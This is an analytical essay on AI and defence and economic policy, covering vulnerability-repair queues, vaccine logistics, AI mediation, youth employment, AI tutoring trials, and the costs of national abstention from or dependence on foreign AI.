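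Old systems help attackers even more. When a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and everyone who hasn't installed the update is in more danger. Users once had some time to install it, since working out how to exploit a newly published flaw took skilled people. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview could do this for flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, for about $2,000 each.

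Keeping a flaw secret until the repair is ready has also become less reliable. The maintainers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, have seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. They now plan to release repairs more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers could find the same flaws too. This overlap is also why defensive searches are worth doing, since repairing a flaw protects people only if an attacker could otherwise have found it.

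### The repair queue

Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws at once in a water company's software, and the company's engineers can repair 20 a week. The last ones will stay open for 50 weeks, and the average wait will be about half a year. A model that found the flaws twice as fast would not shorten these waits, but doubling the repair team would halve them.

| Situation | Weeks until the queue is empty |
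|---|---|
| 20 repairs a week | 50 |
| 40 repairs a week | 25 |
| 20 repairs a week, but one in five is wrong and has to be redone | about 63 |
| 20 repairs a week, and the model finds 10 new flaws a week | 100 |
| 20 repairs a week, and the model finds 20 new flaws a week | never |

The share of wrong repairs in the third row is close to what Zhang and colleagues found among the better finalists. The last row is the most troubling because the queue may never shrink if searching continues.

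The order of repair may matter as much as the speed. If 40 of the 1,000 flaws are dangerous and the engineers know which ones, they can repair those in two weeks. If they don't know and work through the list at random, a dangerous flaw stays open for about 25 weeks on average.

Dangerous flaws do seem to be a small minority. Hackaday reported that of roughly 95,000 flaws added to the main public catalogue in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is a reason not to panic about the total. But a flaw gets onto the list only after someone notices an attack, so the water company can't use the list to predict which of its flaws attackers will use next. AI that predicts this well might help the company more than AI that finds another thousand flaws.

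The 1,000 flaws were there before the model found them, and once attackers have a similar model, not knowing about the flaws won't protect the water company. Not looking was more reasonable when searching was expensive and attackers were also unlikely to find most flaws. A list of unrepaired flaws does create a new danger, because somebody could steal it, so the search is most useful to a company that can act on the results and keep them secret until it has.

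### How long do repairs take?

In 2026, whether AI findings led to repairs depended mainly on who was responsible for the code. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code. A company with paid engineers and the right to change its software can evidently fix many of the flaws that AI finds.

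Volunteers have had a much harder time. The team behind OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of internet traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it received about 70 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the Linux project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

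These teams are often small. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That average can include only flaws already repaired, and at the time maintainers had repaired just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, so the share repaired should have risen as maintainers caught up. The later dashboard puts the share at 12%, which gives little sign that they did, although it covers flaws of every severity and can't be compared directly.

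Users then have to install the repair, and this often takes longer than writing it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites research, also cited by IBM and the software company Red Hat, in which serious flaws in applications took about 55 days to fix on average, and half of the flaws in components from other suppliers were still there after 358 days. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat executive estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days to install a critical repair. Red Hat sells help with this problem, and the three figures measure different things, but all are far longer than the few hours that Mythos Preview needed. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH in November, the US government gave its agencies three days to install the repair.

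Part of the delay comes from thousands of organisations doing the same work separately. IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in one common component and estimated that it could affect 285,000 business applications. Repairing the applications one by one would take engineers 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours each.

Several projects now try to share this work. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested repairs. The US government has started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports and repairs. OpenAI pays security experts to check findings and repairs before they reach volunteer maintainers, which addresses Stenberg's complaint. In the first five-day trial, the experts and maintainers merged dozens of repairs, though the search had produced hundreds of issues to review.

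None of these figures shows whether users are safer. Garrity discussed VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). The number of reported flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers used had not grown from the year before. Defenders may be keeping up, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models, or investigators may not have noticed the attacks yet. The data can't separate these explanations, so it is too early to credit the early-access programmes with preventing anything, or to say that AI has already given attackers an advantage over defenders.

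### Why biology is harder

A software fix can be copied almost for free, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and injected one dose at a time. This is why Brundage thinks AI work on vaccines can't stop a very contagious outbreak if distribution is too slow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vaccine takes 60 days to design and 200 days to test, produce and distribute. AI that cuts the design time to one day reduces the total from 260 days to 201. That could save many lives, but if the virus spreads around the world in three months, the vaccine will still arrive too late for most people. AI might also cut some of the other 200 days, for example by planning deliveries, but it can't remove the need for factories, refrigerators and nurses.

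Brundage therefore considers physical defences essential. They include ventilation and far-ultraviolet light, which can disable airborne germs and appears to be much safer for people than the usual germicidal ultraviolet. These measures work even against a virus that nobody has identified yet, much as general precautions protect a computer network before anyone has found a particular flaw. But unlike a software update, they have to be physically installed in schools, offices and hospitals before an outbreak begins.

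Software can do more where biological defence depends on information, such as in screening orders for synthetic DNA or spotting an unusual pathogen in test results. Attackers face physical limits too, so biology doesn't automatically favour them. But the physical limits on defenders mean that a country can't judge its protection against biological attack by the quality of its AI.

### Can AI improve judgment and agreement?

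Some of the most important defensive decisions are political, such as whether to close schools or whether two rival countries should slow down AI development together. Brundage suggests AI could advise officials and help them avoid groupthink, simulate how a crisis might unfold, or mediate between parties whose talks have stalled. Before giving an AI mediator confidential information, each side would need to be extremely sure it wouldn't leak secrets or favour the other side. Each could use its own AI to check the mediator. Brundage calls these uses speculative and says nobody treats them as urgent.

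Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a simpler kind of mediation in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a political question. An AI drafted a statement that the whole group might support, then revised it after the members criticised it. More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The members' views also tended to move closer together.

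The experiment measured how people rated the statements and how their opinions changed. The results are useful evidence that AI can express common ground, but the 56% preference was modest, and participants had little to lose by agreeing. Governments negotiating over AI may lose money or military strength by agreeing, and they need a way to verify that the other side complies.

Forecasting is easier to score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave 70% to something that then happened scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Averaging scores over hundreds of questions allows a fair comparison between AI and people. But the questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored, while a government deciding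 whether to halt a dangerous project needs a forecast about something that has never happened before. A good record on elections and prices is only weak evidence that such a forecast will be right.

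## Can AI help an economy adjust to AI?

Some people argue that AI can help an economy cope with the disruption AI causes. They say that if a country starts using AI early, its workers learn skills employers will want, its firms learn how to reorganise around the technology, and its public services get better tools for training people and matching them to jobs. Experiments support parts of this argument. AI has helped teach schoolchildren, conducted useful job interviews, and made programmers produce much more code. But none of these studies followed people who had lost their jobs to AI, so it is still a guess that the benefits would reach them.

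### Productivity is not adjustment

Productivity is how much people produce for a given amount of work. Adjustment is about whether people who lose work find other work that pays about as well, and whether weak firms recover. An economy can do well on productivity even if it adjusts badly.

Suppose 100 people at a call centre handle 10,000 enquiries a week, and AI lets each of them handle twice as many. If the lower cost attracts enough new clients to bring in 20,000 enquiries, the centre still needs all 100 people. If the number stays at 10,000, it needs only 50. The other 50 might find similar jobs within a few months or still be looking two years later. Productivity at the call centre doubles in all these cases, so a study of how much faster people work with AI can't establish whether an economy is adjusting.

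### Who is losing work?

The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

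Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem to have caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, since young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom.

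AI is not the only possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Remote work is another possibility, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested using data on each occupation from the economists Lambert and Schindler. The table uses firms with records going back to 2018 to compare the most and least exposed groups of occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25 |
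|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains about a seventh of it. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, what remains could be due to chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But AI could also be hurting graduates in particular, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a weak market for graduates doesn't easily explain.

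There are other reasons for caution. More and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI has probably contributed to it, but nobody knows how much.

### Can AI teach people new skills?

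Someone who loses work to AI may need to learn a different job, and a personal AI tutor that costs almost nothing would help a lot. The best trials of AI tutoring have taken place in schools.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for the World Bank in nine Nigerian secondary schools. Pupils who volunteered entered a lottery, and the winners could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot on topics from their English course, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task. The winners then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the losers on a test of English, AI and digital skills, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations. The winners also did better on the ordinary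 school exam, which covered the whole year's work.

These are large gains for six weeks, but the losers of the lottery got no extra lessons. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways and still found a gain. Their forecast for a full school year, a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, is much less reliable because it assumes pupils would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

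Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that avoided the problem of extra lessons by giving all classes the same number of maths lessons. Some teachers used the company's AI in half of their normal lessons, while other classes went without it. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils, and those in the AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations over about two months, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

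In Tennessee the results were much weaker. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools for two years as pupils practised maths on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. Most hardly used the tutor. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

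In the Nigeria and Sierra Leone trials, a teacher built the lesson around the AI, while in the Tennessee trial the pupils had to decide to ask for help. The three trials differ in many other ways, but this difference matters a lot for retraining because a laid-off worker studying alone at home is more like the Tennessee pupils.

In both African trials, pupils who were already ahead gained the most, and in Nigeria, pupils from better-off families also gained the most. Google acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps between pupils. If adults respond the same way, AI training will most help workers who would have coped without it.

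### Can AI match people to jobs?

A worker with the right skills still has to find an employer who recognises those skills. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether AI could help, using about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

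Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. The AI's interviewees were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The AI covered more of the required topics, and its interviewees reported sex discrimination about half as often. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

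The AI also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems disrupted 7% of interviews. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.

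This is good evidence that AI can collect useful information about applicants, but a higher offer rate doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. An employer with 1,000 vacancies might fill them sooner if more of its applicants pass, but it still has only 1,000 vacancies. Better interviews can help people find work sooner, in jobs they are more likely to keep. But they can't make up for a fall in the number of jobs, and customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

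Another problem for public employment offices is that a matching system may work well on average but badly for some groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public service. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate and vacancy records. The system appeared to treat groups equally overall, but this hid disparities by age and salary. Older workers who lose their jobs may find it especially hard to find new work, so an office that checks only the averages could fail some of the people who most need its help.

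### Why faster work may not create growth

AI might also help displaced workers indirectly. If it makes firms more productive, they might grow and hire more people. But that growth requires faster work on individual tasks to lead to more products that customers want.

In software, only part of the gain from AI shows up in released products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%, and autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. App stores had somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

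Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI work is useless without extra human work.

A standard formula shows what a value of 0.25 implies. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the work that still takes people, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

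output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI raises A by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%. But if people could then double H as well, output would reach 2.27 times its original level. (The equal weights are an assumption, so these figures are only illustrative.)

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bottleneck inside one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within a year. The active developers among the 802 studied averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 by April 2026. The paper's main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, a 46% increase, because other things changed at the company too.

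Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues couldn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

The study contains some of the best evidence for starting early. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use over the following months. A firm that waits may therefore need months to catch up, even if it buys the same tools. It's hard to be sure, because productive developers may use AI more and the models were improving at the same time.

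The results are less encouraging for weak firms. AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, and its monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. A struggling firm with old software and little cash would probably gain less from AI than this company did, and its stronger competitors could pull further ahead.

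### Does adoption cause the disruption?

One objection to early adoption is that it causes the disruption it is supposed to reduce. If firms didn't use AI, they wouldn't replace junior staff with it. Giving those people an AI tutor afterwards would be a poor substitute for letting them keep their jobs.

The payroll data partly support this objection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. In occupations with more delegation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew less, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. Working alongside AI was not associated with lower employment for young people, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

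The advice to adopt AI early is too vague, because it covers both firms that use AI to train junior staff and firms that use it to avoid hiring them. Each firm also has a reason to choose the cheapest option, even if that is bad for the economy as a whole. However, the difference between occupations may have other causes, and a government couldn't easily order firms to use AI in only one way.

Abstaining from AI could protect a country's junior jobs from domestic adoption for a while, but its firms would still have to compete with foreign firms that use AI.

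The effect on training may be worse than the immediate loss of jobs. People learn much of a profession by practicing it in junior jobs. The company that He and colleagues studied needed experienced engineers to review what AI had written. If firms stop hiring beginners, they may have too few experienced reviewers in ten years, unless AI no longer needs human review by then. Such a shortage would mean that adopting AI had reduced the human skill its benefits depend on. It is too early for data on this.

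### What retraining, income support and competition policy add

Even an excellent AI tutor doesn't replace the wages a worker loses while retraining. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $3,500 a month needs a six-month, full-time course that costs $2,000. Including her lost pay, retraining costs her $23,000. If an AI tutor makes the course free and cuts it to four months, the cost falls to $14,000, all of it lost pay. Income support covers that cost and also lets her turn down a bad job while she trains for a better one.

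Unlike a tutor, a retraining programme can also give a worker supervised practice, award a certificate that employers trust, and persuade a local firm to interview everyone who finishes. A teacher who expects her on Monday morning may help with the problem that Oreopoulos and Low found in Tennessee. The programme only works if it trains people for jobs that have vacancies.

The payroll data also suggest that support for laid-off workers would miss many of the people affected. If firms mainly cut back on hiring, the typical person affected is a 23-year-old who never got a first job and so can't claim a benefit that requires a work history. A subsidy for hiring beginners would help this group more directly, though some employers would collect it for people they would have hired anyway.

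Competition policy matters more for weak firms. If a small accounting firm relies on an AI model and the model's supplier starts selling accounting services too, the supplier could raise the price or keep the best version for itself. AI can help the small firm work faster, but it can't make the supplier offer fair terms. A competition authority can, and it can also stop a dominant company from buying the rivals the small firm might have switched to.

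Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* that countries can realistically move into neighbouring industries over five to ten years, because training workers and developing suppliers takes about that long. The employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI opened in less than four years. AI may shorten some of the training, but displaced people will need another source of income in the meantime.

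## What does a country lose if it declines to use AI?

Most countries will never build a frontier model, so their practical choice is how much AI to buy, rent or download from elsewhere. Politicians and AI companies often tell them to adopt it quickly or fall behind. This warning makes claims about both growth and security. The growth claim assumes that countries which adopt late stay behind, an assumption economists have studied for other technologies.

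### The argument and who makes it

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI raises a country's output and improves its security.
2. Other countries will adopt AI.
3. A country that adopts AI late can't easily catch up.
4. So abstaining from AI costs more than using it.

New Zealand's government makes almost this argument in the national AI strategy that its business ministry, MBIE, published in 2025. In *Why New Zealand needs an AI strategy*, MBIE writes, "Either we embrace AI or risk being left behind", and expects gains in farming, healthcare and education. The strategy's conclusion argues that doing nothing may cost more than adopting AI effectively. MBIE prefers helping firms use AI to building foundation models, the large general models that other products rely on, so its argument is only against declining to use AI. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, made a similar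 case on behalf of OpenAI at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026.

OpenAI earns money when other countries adopt AI, so Osborne's advice is also a sales pitch. New Zealand's ministry doesn't sell AI, but its strategy advertises the country to foreign investors. The American government has an interest too. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes new ways for US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, to finance exports of American AI technology. But some people without a product to sell also want wider adoption. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* calls the ability to adopt AI safely a "critical prerequisite" for economic and social gains in poorer countries.

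The argument's conclusion compares the downsides of abstaining from AI with those of using it, but none of its premises covers the downsides of using it. A fair comparison would include the price of AI, the harm from its mistakes, any junior jobs that disappear and the risk of depending on a foreign supplier.

Other countries' choices also matter less than the argument implies. If AI would raise New Zealand's output by 2%, New Zealand gives up that 2% by abstaining, whether or not Australia adopts AI. Australia's choice matters where the two countries' firms compete for the same customers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about catching up, because a delay that a country can easily make up for is not a disaster.

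### What would a delay cost?

Suppose AI adds 0.5% to a country's output each year, and one country starts three years after everyone else. It is 0.5% behind after one year, 1% after two and 1.5% after three. If it closes the gap evenly over the next three years, its total loss is 4.5% of one year's output (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0), or about 16 days of production. If the gap never closes, the country loses 1.5% of its output every year.

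The table compares these cases with a country that starts on time but gets only half the benefit. It assumes that the gains continue for 20 years and ignores other growth.

| Country | Gap after 3 years | Gap after 20 years | Total loss over 20 years, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts three years late, then catches up | 1.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Starts three years late, never catches up | 1.5% | 1.5% | 28.5% |
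| Starts on time, gets half the benefit | 0.75% | 5% | 52.5% |

The country that starts on time but uses AI badly loses the most. A government that rushes to buy AI but neglects training could therefore do worse than one that waits three years and prepares properly.

The 0.5% is only an assumption. *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026), a brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that generative AI raised productivity by 0.8% in Europe and 0.7% in the United States over five years. Europe's figure is about 0.16% a year. At that rate, a three-year delay followed by a three-year recovery would cost about 1.4% of one year's output. But firms hardly used generative AI in the first part of those five years, and the models have improved a great deal since, so the future gain could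 well be larger.

### Do late adopters catch up?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied how 15 earlier technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread across 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there, which averaged 45 years. Differences in these lags accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

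A working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), shows how a lag becomes an income gap in their model:

income gap ≈ [g / (1 − α)] × extra years of lag

Here g is the yearly growth in productivity, and α is the weight of capital, such as machines and buildings, in production. With their values for the United States, 1.4% for g and 0.3 for α, each extra year of lag lowers income by about 2%. A country that adopted every new technology three years late would be about 6% poorer. In the example above, a three-year delay in AI alone lowered income by 1.5%, so the assumed 0.5% a year implies that AI will contribute a quarter as much as all new technology did in the past. That is a lot for a single technology, though not absurd.

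These results support the warning about falling behind, but they don't show that adopting technologies late causes poverty. A country with poor schools and unreliable electricity may adopt technologies late and be poor for reasons other than the delay. Comin and Hobijn didn't try to explain why some countries adopt sooner than others.

Their country histories also show that late adopters can catch up. Japan was far behind in adopting steamships, and in 1870 its income per person was 42% of the average for today's members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adopted later inventions about as fast as the leaders, and by 1980 its income was 26% above that average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took even longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as the OECD countries. Their incomes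 grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. However, Japan took about a century to catch up, and its people were poorer in the meantime.

The date of adoption also seems to matter less than it used to. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. A country with one telephone for every hundred people, for example, has adopted the telephone but doesn't get much benefit from it. Comin and Mestieri attribute a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century to adoption lags, and the growing gap in the twentieth century to intensity of use.

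Newer data show a similar pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), written for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the research to 31 technologies in 139 countries but did not include AI. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000, but developing economies used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

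Mobile networks look like an encouraging exception, with an intensity of 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, but these figures are based on how many people live within range of a signal, which is a poor measure of how much people use the networks. Fink and colleagues see the figures as evidence of leapfrogging, in which poorer countries skip an older technology and go straight to a newer one. By my reading of their estimates, intensity is only about 43% for mobile phones themselves and about 44% for the internet.

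*The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2016) calls the potential for leapfrogging "over-hyped". Comin advises poor countries to invest in the knowledge they need to adapt imported technologies and use them well.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, which mattered more than inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany excelled at chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to work across its factories. If this also holds for smaller countries, New Zealand is right not to worry about building its own models, but in addition to licences for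 other countries' models it would need many people who can use them well.

Countries could find it easier to catch up in AI than in steel or railways. A country that starts in 2029 can rent the models of 2029 without first working through those of 2026. But it can't rent a workforce that knows how to use them, and firms may need months or years to reorganise. Rapid AI progress could make catching up harder if early adopters improve faster than latecomers can learn. None of the historical data covers a technology that changes this quickly, so the premise that latecomers can't catch up remains unproven for AI.

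### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is the closest thing to a natural experiment in abstention. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies more than 36,000 GitHub users. It compares the change in Italian users' activity between the four working days before the ban and the four after with the change in Austria, France and Spain.

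The ban had no significant effect on Italian users' overall output. About 23% of users produced something on a typical day, and a fall of more than about 4% in that share is unlikely given the margin of error. Italians became about a third less likely to close "issues", GitHub's term for reported bugs and other tasks, but few users closed one on any given day.

Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of its answers were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

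The often-quoted finding that the ban cut Italian developers' output by half is poor evidence that a country can't do without AI. It comes from an earlier version of the research, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which the 2024 paper replaced. The earlier version studied about 8,000 users, and the 50% referred to software releases by those who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing something fell by about half from a base of 2.4% and recovered after two working days, while their total activity didn't fall significantly.

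The later study is also poor evidence that a country can do without AI. The ban covered one chatbot, while GitHub's own coding assistant and rival chatbots such as Claude remained available. Searches for tools to get around internet blocks jumped within days. Four days without ChatGPT had little effect on a programmer's skills, but ten years without any AI might leave a whole industry using methods that its competitors have abandoned. The chatbot of 2023 was also far less useful than the agents of 2026. China blocks ChatGPT permanently, but it has its own models, so it isn't a test of abstention either.

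### Why a government needs people who understand AI

The security argument is stronger because refusing to use AI doesn't keep other people's AI out. A criminal abroad can use a model to write convincing scam messages to pensioners, or to search a power company's software for flaws. The country's citizens can still reach foreign chatbots, as the Italians did, and its imported software may contain AI that nobody asked for.

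A government without AI experts would struggle to manage the risks of AI. If a company offers the tax office a model that detects fraud, someone other than the seller should also check whether it wrongly flags honest firms. If an intruder breaks into the tax office's network, investigators need to know what an attack by an AI agent looks like. And if other governments propose a treaty that limits the compute used to train a model, the country's diplomats need to know whether a developer could evade the limit through distillation.

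National AI security institutes exist to provide this kind of knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't build frontier models, but its staff can test them, as they did with Mythos Preview. British ministers therefore don't have to rely entirely on a company's account of what its model can do. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have set up similar bodies.

*What the India AI summit taught us* (The National, 2026) argues that governments across the Global South should be able to examine how the AI they adopt makes decisions, where it fails and how well it works for their own people. They can do this without training a large language model. Several small countries could share an institute to do this work. Kerry and Mishra recommend that countries cooperate on evaluation and pool their compute by region.

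This is a good argument for employing experts and for using AI in cyber defence, but it doesn't show that schools, courts and hospitals should all adopt AI. A country with 50 excellent testers could still keep AI out of its courts, perhaps on the testers' advice.

Widespread use might still help the experts. People who see how local firms use AI will discover failures that don't show up in a laboratory. A company may also be more willing to give early access to a government whose country has many paying customers. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

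### Depending on someone else's AI

A country that uses AI without building it can lose access overnight, as happened when the United States imposed export controls in June 2026. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reported that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models* (The Nation, Thailand) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as use abroad. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

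According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic received no specific explanation of the national security concerns behind the order. It believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safety limits. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already public. Whether or not the order was justified, foreign customers had no say in it and went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

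The Policy Center for the New South warns that the United States or China could use such a cut-off to pressure other countries. It estimates that the two countries control 90% of the world's computing power. It also cites Ukraine, which briefly lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2022 and 2023 while relying on it to fight Russia.

Losing AI after adopting it can be worse than never having had it, so refusing AI for fear of losing it can make sense, even though a country that refuses goes without AI every day. Suppose 100 clerks process a country's tax returns. The tax office adopts AI, keeps 40 of them and gets the same work done. If the AI then becomes unavailable for 19 days, 40 clerks have to do the work of 100, and by the end they are behind by more than 11 days of the original office's work. An office that never adopted AI would have no backlog, though it would have paid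 the other 60 clerks all along.

A fallback would make the loss much smaller. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so customers who could switch to one of them kept working, with some loss of quality. A government could also keep an open-weight model on its own servers, where a foreign supplier can't switch it off. It would still depend on imported chips, and it might have to settle for a weaker model.

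The Policy Center for the New South thinks most countries should follow what it calls the "Singapore" approach, importing AI from several suppliers while keeping national control over standards, data and overall strategy. Building everything at home would be very difficult, and even the European Union should attempt it only for selected technologies. But using several suppliers from the same country doesn't protect against an order from that country's government, so a cautious buyer would want at least one fallback that no single government controls.

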